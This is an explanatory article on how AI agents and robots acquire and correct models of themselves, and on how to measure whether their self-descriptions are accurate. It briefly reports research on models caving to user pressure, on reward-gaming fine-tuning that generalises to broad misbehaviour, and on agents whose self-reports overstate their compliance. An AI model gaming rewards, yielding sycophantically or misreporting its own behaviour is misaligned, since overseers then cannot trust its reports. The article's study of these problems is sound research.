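# How AI agents acquire models of themselves, and whether consistent self-descriptions are accurate

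## What is a self-model, and when is it accurate?

A self-model is the information that an AI agent holds and uses about itself: what it is, how its body or software works, what it can do, how it tends to act and what state it is in. Robots use self-models to plan movements without trying each one out. Agents built on language models also have self-models, partly in text that developers write for them and partly in what the models learned during training. People usually supply the first version, and the agent may revise it as it acts and gets feedback.

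An agent's description of itself can be wrong. The agent may overrate its skill at a task or claim a habit it doesn't have, and it may give the same wrong answer every time someone asks. Consistency among its answers is therefore separate from accuracy, which here means agreement with something people measure outside the self-description.

### Agents, models and seeds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. The report's examples are software, but a robot that plans its own movements also fits the definition. Most software agents contain a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to handle language. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that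 determine its output for a given input. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular purpose by training it on more data. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it.

An agent includes a model and the prompt, tools and software around it, so two agents with identical weights can differ in what they can do. The statement "I cannot run code" may be true of only one of them. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluators document the system version and test setup along with their results. Checking a self-description also requires first establishing which system it describes.

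The definition requires that the agent use the information, not just hold it, because a system can contain information that doesn't affect its judgments. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) distinguishes the information that someone could in principle recover by examining a system's internal states from the information that shapes the system's judgments about its own conclusions. A probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, detects information the system contains but does not show that the agent uses it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies a similar test to an agent's records, counting only those the agent can use to choose, verify or revise later actions. By that test, a log of past failures that the agent never opens is not part of its self-model.

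Roboticists tend to use the term more narrowly. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022) describes self-modelling as the process by which an agent learns a predictive model of its own dynamics, such as a model of where its hand will end up after a motor command.

The seed is the first version of a self-model, and people supply it as code, a prompt, a file or training text. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) describes how engineers typically create a robot's seed by taking the lengths and angles of the limbs from the design drawings and writing them into a geometric model by hand. The robot can then calibrate that model by watching and touching itself.

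A self-report is an agent's answer to a question about itself. Self-reports are imperfect evidence about a self-model, since an agent might hold correct information and still give a false answer.

### Five things a self-model can be about

An agent can be right about its version number and badly wrong about its success rate. It helps to distinguish five kinds of claims an agent can make about itself, because checking them requires different measurements.

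| Subject | Sample claim | Measured truth |
|---|---|---|
| Identity facts | "I am version 2 of this model" | The developer's records and the configuration of the running system |
| Body or architecture | "My forearm is 30 cm long"; "my network has 80 layers" | Measurement of the hardware or inspection of the software |
| Abilities | "I solve 70% of tasks like this" | The success rate over many attempts, with an outside check on each |
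| Dispositions | "I give up a correct answer 10% of the time when a user objects" | The frequency of the act across a class of situations |
| Momentary internal states | "My output is very random just now" | The value of the state, where an experimenter has set it or can read it |

Researchers make similar distinctions under other names. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) treats knowledge of one's own correctness, behavioural tendencies and internal states as distinct forms of self-knowledge. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal, gives an agent separate entries for identity, capability, uncertainty and current operation. It also includes the sensible rule that nobody should trust an entry merely because the language model wrote it.

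A self-model's accuracy is easiest to check when it describes a body, because other people can measure the body themselves. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) overlays the shape that a robot's self-model predicts on the robot's true shape. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) presents a self-model that predicts only whether the robot's body occupies a given point in space when its joints are in a given position. The paper reports the model's error as a share of the workspace.

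Abilities and dispositions are harder to measure because both are rates. A rate is defined only for a specified class of situations and conditions, and estimating it takes repeated trials. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measure how often a model caves in to a user. They ask the model exam questions, have the user insist on a different option after each correct answer, and record how often the model abandons its answer in each school subject. The model's forecast of that frequency is a self-prediction, which is a forecast of its own answer, behaviour or success that researchers then score against what it does.

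An agent needs more knowledge to predict its abilities than to predict its other behavior. It can predict whether it will give in to pressure by knowing only what it would do, but to predict whether it will answer correctly, it must also know something about the correct answer. An agent could therefore foresee its every word and still misjudge its success rate. Predicting one answer is also different from predicting a disposition, since an agent might foresee its reply to a particular prompt without knowing how often it replies that way across a thousand prompts.

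Reports about momentary internal states are the hardest to check, since there is often no independent reading to compare them with. Experimenters address this by studying states they control. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's word choices are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers insert the representation of a known concept into the model's activity. Comșa and Shanahan write "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid assuming consciousness. They require an introspective report to be accurate and to be caused in part by the state it describes.

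### Reports and instructions

The sentence "You are careful with private data" can be a report, which is true or false depending on how the agent behaves, or an instruction, which sets a target for the agent. Suppose the agent leaks private data in one conversation out of twenty. Someone should then correct the sentence if it was a report, or the agent if it was an instruction.

Engineers use "specification" to mean an instruction. The Singapore Consensus, for instance, defines it as a statement of desired system behaviour. The specifications that people write for AI agents usually mix instructions with descriptions of the agent. The interview prompt in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) is an unusually clear example. It gives each agent in a simulated society scores between 0 and 1 for its own cooperativeness, risk-taking and expressiveness, along with an instruction to stay consistent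 with this profile and invent nothing that contradicts it. An agent that then describes itself as cooperative has followed the instruction, and its answer would fit the profile equally well if the scores were wrong.

An agent's description of itself can also change its behaviour. If a developer finds that an agent refuses 30% of requests for medical advice and writes that figure into its prompt, the agent might then refuse 45%, which would make the description wrong. Let s be the stated rate and f(s) the agent's actual rate once it has adopted s. The description stays correct only if f(s) = s, and a self-model with this property is called a fixed point. Fine-tuning an agent to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, because the same weights produce both. This change is called behavioural drift.

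### Measuring accuracy

An agent attempts four kinds of task equally often, with true success rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Seed A estimates its success rate at 0.8 for all four, while seed B estimates 0.95, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.6. Which seed's estimates are more accurate?

Whether a self-model is accurate depends on the measure of accuracy. Here p is a stated rate, y is the measured rate, and n is the number of kinds of task.

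- Mean absolute error is (1/n) Σ|p − y|, the average size of the miss. Seed A misses by 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, which averages to 0.30. Seed B averages 0.225.
- Signed bias is (1/n) Σ(p − y), which keeps the direction of each miss. A positive value means overstatement. Seed A scores +0.25, because it understates the easiest tasks slightly, and Seed B +0.225. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, use the same difference, predicted minus true success rate, as their definition of overconfidence.
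- Correlation asks whether the stated rates rise and fall in step with the measured ones, whatever their level. It runs from −1 to 1. Seed B reaches exactly 1, because each of its figures is half the true rate plus 0.5. Seed A never varies, so its correlation has no defined value, and Blandfort and Pawar score such a constant prediction as zero.

Two further measures apply to forecasts about single attempts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the attempts to which it assigns 0.8 succeed. Calibration error is computed by grouping forecasts with similar stated probabilities, taking the gap between the average forecast and the share of successes in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures, usually measured by AUROC, the area under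 the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

It is worth adding a third self-model that knows only the agent's overall average and gives 0.55 for everything.

| Self-model | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | Calibration error | Correlation | AUROC |
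|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A (0.8 for all) | 0.30 | +0.25 | 0.25 | none | 0.50 |
| Seed B (0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.225 | +0.225 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Average only (0.55 for all) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 |

The bottom row has perfect calibration and no idea which tasks are hard. This is why Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report calibration error and AUROC side by side: neither can stand in for the other. Seed B has the opposite fault. Its ranking is flawless and its level far too high, a fault that an outsider with measured rates could repair by doubling each figure and subtracting 1. No arithmetic can repair Seed A, which gives the same number for every task. (Seed B's AUROC stops at 0.80 because chance decides single attempts. An agent that knew all four true rates would score the same.)

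The choice of measure has practical consequences. An agent that must pick the more promising of two tasks does well with Seed B. But suppose success pays one dollar and failure costs one, so a task is worth attempting only when the chance of success exceeds one half. Every figure in Seed B exceeds one half, so the agent would accept every task, including those it fails four times out of five, just as it would with Seed A.

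We also need to specify when the model makes its estimate. Barkan and colleagues distinguish estimates made before an attempt from those made afterwards, when the model can see its own answer. Only estimates made before the attempt can help the model decide whether to start.

Measured rates are uncertain, which limits how well any self-model can score. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measurements. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it by simulating repeated measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between them. In the four-task example, the ceiling would be roughly 0.9 with ten attempts at each kind of task and roughly 0.7 with two. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore respectable with two attempts but disappointing with ten.

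A low self-prediction score does not prove that the agent lacks self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar list other possible causes: the researcher may word the question badly, the agent may misunderstand it, the agent may have the right information but give a different answer, or the behavioural test or its scoring may misrepresent what the agent does.

A high score also doesn't prove that the agent knows anything about itself in particular. Privileged access is an agent's ability to know something about itself that an observer with the same evidence could not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) frames the question for language models this way, with an outside observer who sees the same behavioural data. A simpler check is the generic-subject control, in which researchers ask the same question about AI agents in general. If a model's answer to "How often would a capable AI agent cave in?"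 predicts its behaviour as well as its answer to "How often would you?", the second answer was probably not specific to that model.

### Kinds of self-consistency

Self-consistency is agreement among an agent's own reports. The simplest kind is agreement under repetition, which researchers test by asking the same question many times and checking whether the answer changes. Some authors use "self-consistency" only for this kind. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) scores it separately from agreement across paraphrases and from agreement across contexts.

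Rewording a question tests whether the answer stays the same when only the form changes. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) counts translation as rewording, so an agent that claims a success rate of 0.8 in English should claim 0.8 in Dutch. Logical consistency applies to different questions whose answers constrain one another. The checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) include negation and Bayes' rule. Under negation, an agent that puts its chance of success at 0.8 must put its chance of failure at 0.2. Under Bayes' rule, its success rate on long tasks times the share of tasks that are long must equal its overall success rate times the share of successes that are long. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) also lists symmetry and transitivity. Under transitivity, an agent that rates itself better at algebra than geometry,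 and better at geometry than statistics, should not rank statistics above algebra.

The remaining kind is agreement across copies, which researchers test by asking several instances of the same agent the same question. The instances can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) points out that a language model may take on different personas in different contexts, so each of two contradictory reports could be true in the context where the model gave it.

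All of these tests compare an agent's self-reports with each other. An agent that holds Seed A could pass them all by answering 0.8 every time, in each language and from each copy, and its mean absolute error would still be 0.30. Researchers sometimes also call an agent consistent when its behaviour matches its stated habits, but that is a test of accuracy, because it compares the self-description with a measurement from outside it.

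## How can a human-written description give an agent its first self-model?

People give agents a first self-model in three main ways. Designers can write a formal model of a program's parts, a developer or user can describe a language model in its prompt, and a developer can train a language model on text about itself. Language models also pick up a self-description from ordinary writing about AI, even though nobody wrote it for that purpose.

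### A program with a model of its own tasks

Eleni Stroulia and Ashok Goel built Autognostic, a program that repairs another program by consulting a model of how that program works. In *Learning Problem-Solving Concepts by Reflecting on Problem Solving* (1994), they attached it to Router, which plans routes between street intersections. Router had no model of its own reasoning, so they wrote one. They treated the two programs as a single system that can reason about itself.

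The model divides route planning into subtasks, each with a specified input, a specified output and a relation that should hold between them. Router first looks up a neighbourhood that contains the start and one that contains the goal. It then searches its memory for a similar route. If it finds none, and the start and goal are in the same neighbourhood, it builds a route one intersection at a time without leaving that neighbourhood. Router's large neighbourhoods contain the major streets, and the small neighbourhoods nested inside them contain the minor streets.

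In the paper's main example, Router planned a valid route with three legs, but a shorter one with two legs existed. Autognostic received the shorter route as feedback, and a repair followed.

1. Autognostic checked the shorter route against the description of route planning as a whole. The route started and ended in the right places, so Router should have been able to produce it, and the fault had to lie in a subtask.
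2. The record of the run pointed to the subtask that extends the route. According to the model, every intersection on a route must lie in the chosen neighbourhood, and the shorter route broke that rule.
3. Autognostic looked for a neighbourhood that did contain every intersection on the shorter route. It found a smaller one.
4. It then examined the subtask that looks up the neighbourhood. The model required only that the neighbourhood contain the starting point, which was true of both the large one and the small one. Nothing in Router's design favoured the small one.
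5. Autognostic searched for a relation that would tell the two apart and found that the large neighbourhood covers the small one. It added a new subtask that selects the most specific neighbourhood available.

Autognostic could create the new subtask and update the model by itself. It could not rewrite Router's lookup function to return a list of neighbourhoods instead of one, so a human programmer did that at its suggestion. Router then found the shorter route.

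This procedure can trace a failure only to a part that the model includes. Stroulia and Goel's later paper, *Evaluating a PSM specification language in Adaptive Design*, reports that people can write several correct models of the same program, which differ in how they divide it up and how much detail they give. These differences affect what Autognostic can repair, and a correct model can still be too coarse to help. If a model lumps many steps into one large subtask, Autognostic may trace a failure to that subtask but have no usable change to propose.

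The same paper tests whether many repairs in a row make Router better. The researchers generated 150 random routing problems and drew three training sets of 40 from them. They used each set twice, once with the shortest route as feedback and once with the route that took the fewest search steps to find. After each round of training, Router attempted all 150 problems again, and it improved by a statistically significant amount every time. Some of the gain may come from answers Router had already received, because the test problems included the training problems. The result is also limited as evidence about self-models, because the researchers measured Router's routes and search effort but not whether Autognostic's model of Router had become more accurate.

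A good self-model can also reveal a failure before anybody reports it. Stroulia and Goel describe a simulated robot, Reflecs, that had to fetch a box. It got close and then began to oscillate in small steps, because one routine pulled it towards the box while another pushed it away from every stationary object nearby. According to the self-model, each step should have produced a movement clearly greater than zero. When this didn't happen, Autognostic interrupted the robot and replaced the avoidance routine with one that avoids only known obstacles, which did not include the box. Stroulia and Goel had Autognostic keep both versions, since the original is more efficient when the robot has nothing to pick up. Checking every internal step was slow. In five further simulations, a step took 3.44 seconds on average with internal checking and 0.08 seconds when the program only monitored the robot's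 progress from outside.

Autognostic fixes flaws in what a program already does, while Murdock (2000), in *Model-Based Reflection for Agent Evolution*, asks whether a self-model can help a program do something new. Murdock's system, REM, takes a program and a description of its tasks, methods and knowledge. In the main experiment, the program was ADDAM, which plans how to disassemble devices, and the new task was to assemble a roof. REM also received a list of basic actions, such as placing a board and driving a screw, and a statement that assembly is the inverse of disassembly.

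REM used the model to find where in ADDAM it could reverse something. It could turn "unscrew" into "screw" either when ADDAM wrote the action into a plan or when ADDAM later carried it out. Doing both would restore the original action, but the model was not detailed enough to exclude that combination. Although incomplete, the model narrowed the problem to a few choices, and REM settled them by Q-learning, a method of learning from trial and error.

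Murdock compared this approach with Q-learning alone and with Graphplan, a general planning program, on roofs of up to seven boards. When the boards had to be placed in one exact order, the running times of both alternatives grew by several orders of magnitude as boards were added, while REM's stayed fairly steady. On a similar roof without that constraint, Graphplan alone was faster, because adapting ADDAM took more time than it saved. Each method ran only once per roof size, which Murdock admits is unfair to Q-learning because it gets no chance to use what it learns. Repeated runs narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

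Both systems need someone who understands the program well enough to describe it. Murdock says the approach does not suit poorly understood programs, and a language model is an extreme case. Its developers choose the architecture and training data, but training sets the weights, and no designer has a list of the tasks and methods inside them. A designer could still describe the ordinary software around the language model in this way.

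### Correcting the description and changing the agent

When an agent doesn't match its description, people can correct the description to fit the agent or change the agent to fit the description. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Either change can make a self-model accurate.

Stroulia and Goel allow for both, depending on the outcome. If a subtask's output violates the relation in the model but the program still produces an acceptable solution, the model was wrong about the subtask, and Autognostic has reason to revise the model. If the solution is unacceptable, Autognostic looks for something to change in the program or in its knowledge of the world. The Router repair was of the second kind. Router already chose a neighbourhood containing the starting point. Autognostic changed what Router did and then updated the model to match.

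The rule works because something outside the self-model determines which solutions are acceptable. Without that, a mismatch between the description and the program gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

A software agent might be described as always asking before it deletes files when it actually asks 80% of the time. Replacing "always" with "80% of the time" would make the description accurate, but the user would still lose files. Training the agent to ask every time, or adding a software lock that forces it to, would protect the files, but the original description would be accurate only if the change succeeded completely.

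Training that only partly succeeds can make a self-model less accurate. Suppose the agent asks 80% of the time and estimates this correctly. Its developer then trains it on documents that describe it as always asking, after which it asks 90% of the time but claims 100%. Its behaviour has improved by ten percentage points, but its signed bias has gone from 0 to +0.10. A developer who checked only the behaviour or only the self-report would miss this error.

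### Identity files

The simplest way to give a language-model agent an initial self-description is to put it in the prompt. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, keeps this text in a folder. Its documentation lists one file for the agent's persona, boundaries and tone (SOUL.md), one for its name, "vibe" and emoji (IDENTITY.md), and one for operating instructions and memory (AGENTS.md). On the first turn of a new session, the software copies the files' contents into the system prompt, the text that sets up the model before it answers the user. It skips blank files, inserts a marker where a file is missing, and shortens long files, so an agent with a very long file may begin a session with only part of its self-description.

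OpenClaw's documentation calls these files user-editable, but the agent may also be able to edit them if it has permission to write to the folder. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents of this kind that install the tools they need, fix bugs and document what they learn. If an agent correctly notes that a certain tool fails on large files, later sessions start with a better self-model. But a false note is also loaded at the start of every session, alongside the user's text, and the language model has no built-in way to tell which sentences anyone has checked.

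This kind of self-model is also easy to lose. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, which documents how to run OpenClaw in an isolated environment, warns that the files survive a restart but are permanently lost if the user destroys the environment without a backup. The weights would be unaffected, so an agent rebuilt from them would have the same skills but no record of what it had learned about those skills.

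Most of an identity file is instruction, but some sentences seem only to state what the agent is. For example, a prompt could tell a model to think of itself as the current conversation, as the weights, or as a character that many conversations share, without mentioning how it should act. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports experiments in which the identity framing affects a model's behaviour. A sentence about identity can therefore also work as an instruction, even if its author didn't mean it as one. Anyone who edits such a sentence should measure the agent's dispositions again, including those the file doesn't mention.

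### The seed nobody wrote on purpose

By the time a developer writes an identity file for a new language model, pretraining has already exposed the model to an enormous amount of text, some of it about AI. The text about AI includes science fiction, news stories, product manuals, arguments about whether machines can think, and records of people talking to earlier chatbots. Pretraining teaches a model to predict how text continues, so when somebody asks the model what it is, a likely answer is whatever AI systems in that text tend to say, or what people tend to say about them.

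The resulting self-model describes AI assistants in general. It may be right about many things, since most assistants have a lot in common. But it cannot contain measurements of the agent itself, because the agent did not exist when people wrote the text. If the agent is much more capable than its predecessors, text about them will lead it to understate its abilities. Exaggerated marketing or fiction could lead it to overstate them.

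Human writing affects an agent's first self-model even when the writing isn't about AI. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company writes that it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training. A model might therefore explain how it did a sum by giving the method people learn at school, even if its network used a different one.

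The general seed stays in the weights when a developer adds a more specific one, such as an identity file. A file that gives only a name and a tone leaves most questions about the agent unanswered, such as how often it misreads a table. The model can still answer these questions fluently, but it has to draw on something other than the file. This is one reason to suspect that many self-reports are generic, which the generic-subject control can test.

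Researchers can also alter this seed deliberately through synthetic-document fine-tuning, which *Social Priors* (2026) reviews. They generate many documents that treat some claim as true and train a model on them. The claims may concern the world, the model's own situation (for example, how its developers train and grade it) or how AI systems behave. Of these, claims about AI systems in general most resemble the pretraining seed, because the documents need not mention the model at all.

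### Training on a description

Developers can go further and train a model on a description written specifically for it. Anthropic does this at various stages of Claude's training with a constitution that describes Claude's situation and the values the company would like it to have. Claude writes material that teaches the constitution, conversations to which the constitution might apply, and responses that fit it. It also ranks possible responses. Anthropic can use all of this to train later versions of Claude.

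The constitution is therefore both a description and a target. Anthropic calls it a statement of its vision and warns of a gap between intention and reality. It also promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from that vision, for instance in the technical documents that accompany its models. A reader who wants to know what a Claude model does needs those reports, because the constitution sets out only what Anthropic is aiming for.

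One such training process appears in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour in a model that already has a trained character. The paper describes the process's three stages in detail.

1. Claude Opus 4.6 generates documents that describe the rules of a constitution in various settings, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them. At this stage the model learns about the rules by predicting text that mentions them.
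2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes questions to which one of the rules applies. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, answers them with the constitution in its instructions and a request to consider it while reasoning. The researchers keep only the answers that fit the constitution, in their reasoning as well as their final text. They then train on the questions and answers without the accompanying instructions, so that the model learns to respond as if the constitution were in the prompt. This technique is called context distillation.
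3. The model answers more questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each answer against the constitution. The result determines the reward in 60 steps of reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

The second and third stages also include mathematics and programming problems, and the third adds ordinary chat prompts.

The documents can teach a model to state a rule. The filtered answers and the rewards push it to follow the rule, changing the agent to fit the description. None of these three stages includes asking the model how often it follows a rule and comparing its answer with the actual count. The process could therefore produce a model that follows its constitution most of the time and believes that it always does.

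### How far can training make a description true?

A model might learn to repeat a description without acting on it. Asking "Do you respect privacy?" doesn't reveal whether this has happened, because the model can repeat the answer from its training documents. A better test is to put the model in a new situation where respecting privacy has a downside, without mentioning privacy in the question.

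There is evidence that models do more than repeat their training text. *Social Priors* reviews research showing that language models act on statements they saw only during training and can piece together facts spread across many documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies of training on such documents after pretraining but before the stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one study, documents about a constitution improved behaviour on tests of agents that the training had not included, and the improvement could last through later reinforcement learning. In another, training on a model specification influenced what the model generalised from later fine-tuning.

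The effects are uneven, though. The same review cites a study that found positive results in several settings but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure or faced a conflict after fine-tuning. Another study found that the results depended on details of the training set-up and on cues in the context. A disposition that a description presents as unconditional may therefore hold only in some conditions. "I respect privacy" may be true in calm conversations but not when a user keeps pushing, and an average over both would hide the difference.

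*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites evidence that models learn synthetic documents imperfectly when the documents contain negations. Much of what an agent needs to know about itself is negative, such as that it cannot see the user's screen or does not remember yesterday's conversation. If the finding applies to statements like these, a model trained on documents about its limits may end up with a self-model less accurate than the documents. Writing "I see only the text you send me" might be safer than writing "I cannot see your screen", but this would need testing.

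Training can also change the agent in ways that the description leaves out. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of teaching Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. Anthropic worries that Claude could generalise from this rule to seeing itself as an entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and doesn't describe an experiment on this case. But *Social Priors* cites experiments with similar results, in which fine-tuning on insecure code, or on harmless examples of gaming a reward, produced models that misbehaved much more broadly. A developer who trains one habit into a model therefore can't assume that the rest of the description still fits.

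Even perfect training on a description would work for only some kinds of claims. The table below groups examples by what happens when an agent adopts them.

| Sentence in the seed | Effect of adopting it | What makes the sentence true |
|---|---|---|
| "Your name is Ada" | The sentence becomes true | The decision of whoever runs the agent |
| "You are version 2 of this model" | The agent says so | The weights that are actually running |
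| "You ask before deleting files" | The agent may ask more often | How often the agent asks |
| "You solve 90% of these tasks" | The agent may take on more tasks | Skill, tools and the difficulty of the tasks |
| "Your network has 80 layers" | The agent says so | The architecture |
| "Your output is very random just now" | The agent says so | The sampling settings |

Training on descriptions works best for dispositions, because these descriptions are about the agent's choices. If an agent is described as asking before it deletes files, it makes the description true by consistently choosing to ask. But an agent can't choose how many layers it has, so descriptions of its architecture and internal states have to fit the existing agent, unless the developer is willing to build a different one.

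Abilities are less clear-cut, because confidence can affect how an agent works. An agent that expects to succeed may keep going after a first failure and sometimes succeed as a result. Expecting to fail probably has a larger effect. If an agent accepts a file's statement that it can't read images, it may decline every image it receives. The statement then becomes true in practice even if the underlying model reads images well, and the agent never gets the successes that could show it was wrong.

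## How do robots correct a model of their own body?

Changing a robot's model of its body does not change the body. If a forearm is 30 cm long and the model gives 35 cm, the robot will miss what it reaches for, and sensors can measure by how much.

### Choosing movements by disagreement

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that inferred its own shape by moving. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured its body's tilt. The researchers gave it a physics simulator and eight simulated limbs, but did not tell it how the limbs fitted together. A candidate body model could join them in any flat arrangement, including a single long chain.

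The robot worked in a loop.

1. It performed a random movement and recorded the tilt.
2. A search program produced 15 candidate body models whose simulated tilts came close to the readings so far.
3. The robot simulated possible movements on every candidate and picked the one for which their predicted readings differed most.
4. It performed that movement, added the new reading to its data and went back to step 2.

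After 16 physical movements, the robot used the most accurate candidate model of its body to search in simulation for a way to walk forward. Learning by physical trial and error usually takes hundreds or thousands of tests.

Disagreement between candidate models is a good guide to which movement the robot should try next. Suppose two candidates are left. If the robot lifts a front leg, one predicts a tilt of 5 degrees and the other 20. If it bends a back knee, they predict 10 and 11. The robot should lift the front leg, because a reading of 19 degrees would strongly favour the second candidate, whereas after the knee bend a sensor error of one degree could make the wrong candidate look better. If sensor errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large for both movements, the expected evidence grows with the square of the gap between the predictions. The gaps are 15 degrees and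 1 degree, so the robot would have to bend its knee 225 times to learn as much as it would from lifting the leg once.

A reading of 40 degrees would fit neither candidate, so the search would have to produce new ones. An error that both candidates share is harder to find. If the true tilt after the knee bend is 30 degrees, both predictions are badly wrong, but the robot has little reason to try that movement because the predictions nearly agree. An occasional random movement would give it a chance of finding the mistake.

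Bongard and his colleagues compared their method, in which the robot chose its movements, with two that used random movements. One random method performed all 16 movements before doing any modelling, and the other alternated between moving and modelling. Each method got 30 runs and a similar amount of computation. When the robot chose its movements, it found the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 runs and got it wrong in 17. With the random methods, it was correct in 7 and 8 runs, and chance could plausibly explain a difference that small. The average model error is stronger evidence that choosing movements helped. It was 7.3 cm with chosen movements and about 9.7 cm with either random method, a large gap compared with the variation between runs.

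The robot had no independent view of its body, so it could not tell which runs had succeeded. The researchers found that runs whose candidates disagreed more tended to have larger true errors, with a rank correlation of 0.425, so they took the model from the run with the most agreement. Agreement was a moderately useful guide here because each candidate had to fit readings from the physical robot. Without that requirement, all fifteen candidates could have agreed perfectly on the same wrong model.

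The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot restarted the loop from its best earlier model, but the search could now change only the sizes of the limbs, not their arrangement. The shortened leg was 9.7 cm long. On average, the robot's estimate was off by 2.2 cm when it chose its movements and by 4.6 or 5.6 cm when it moved at random. It used a corrected model to find a new gait and moved forward again, though not exactly as its simulation had predicted. Restricting the search suited this injury, but it would have ruled out a correct model of a leg reattached in a different place.

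### Learning a body from data and images

Neural networks have since replaced the list of limbs in many self-models. Evarts (2019), in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, describes how Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson trained a self-model of a four-jointed arm on about 1,000 random trajectories. Chen and colleagues then modeled the shape of the whole body, which they recorded with five depth cameras (cameras that measure distance). *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* used only one ordinary camera. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, combined a learned picture of a six-jointed arm with explicit estimates of the axes its joints turn around.

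| Robot | What people supplied | What the robot learned | Error reached | Recovery from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | Physics simulator, eight limbs | Arrangement and size of the limbs | 7.3 cm on average | New leg length to within 2.2 cm on average |
| Four-jointed arm, 2019 | Learning method, no description of the arm | How the arm moves | About 4 cm | Retrained with a deformed part, little loss of performance |
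| Arm with five depth cameras, 2021 | Calibrated cameras, joint readings | Which points in space the body occupies | About 1% of the workspace | 50 new scans and about 8 minutes of retraining |
| Arm with one camera, 2023 | Camera position, joint readings, geometry of two joints | Which points the body occupies | Measured only in flat images | Retrained with a bent link, predictions improved |
| Six-jointed arm, 2026 | Calibrated cameras, order of the joints, some measured hand positions | Appearance and joint axes | 6.4 mm median | Tests on an intact arm |

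The errors in the table aren't directly comparable because they concern different robots and quantities. Robots also get more help in learning their bodies than phrases such as "from scratch" suggest. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* presents its method as needing no prior knowledge of how the joints move the arm, but the researchers wrote the rotations of the first two joints into the model and aimed the camera at the point where those joints' axes meet. They also painted the arm black and blue and placed it in front of a plain background so that software could pick it out.

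*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) reports that a robot with 12 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, learned a self-model from a single first-person camera rather than one watching it from across the room.

Most of these projects no longer chose movements by disagreement between models. Chen and colleagues moved their physical arm at random and collected 7,888 poses at about eight seconds each, which took roughly 17 and a half hours. They suggest that choosing informative poses could reduce the data needed. Random commands are especially inefficient for soft robots. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) explains that they typically keep the robot within a small part of its reachable states. That project trains an ensemble, a set of models that make separate predictions, and uses uncertainty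 to guide exploration.

People can also design a test to isolate one unknown. Chen and Tan move one joint at a time while the rest of the arm stays rigid, so the change in the hand's position depends only on that joint's axis. A robot agent in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) arrived at a similar procedure for simulated hands that it controlled but had received no model of. It moved single joints, located the white fingertip caps in the wrist camera's image and calculated where the fingertips were. Its estimate of the thumb tip's position was 1.1 mm from its position in the official model.

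### When a good fit hides a bad model

A self-model can reproduce what the cameras record and still be wrong about how the robot moves. Chen and Tan showed this with two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that differed only in their joint axes. One model's axes came from images, and the other's came from measurements of the hand's position. The models produced almost equally good pictures of the arm, differing by about 0.55 decibels on a standard measure of image quality. But the image-based model placed the hand an average of 34.2 mm from its true position, compared with 2.5 mm for the other model.

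The image scores did not even rank the two models reliably. The better model scored higher than the other against a white background but lower against a black one, although the arm and both models' predictions of its motion were the same.

Chen and Tan also used each model to calculate the joint angles that would bring the hand to a target. According to either model, the hand would stop about 0.03 mm from the target. When the simulated arm moved to those angles, the hand missed by 2.3 mm with the better model and 7.6 mm with the image-based one. The 0.03 mm figure measures only how well the calculated angles fit the model, so it can be tiny no matter how wrong the model is. On a simulated four-legged robot, the less accurate model had the smaller calculated error.

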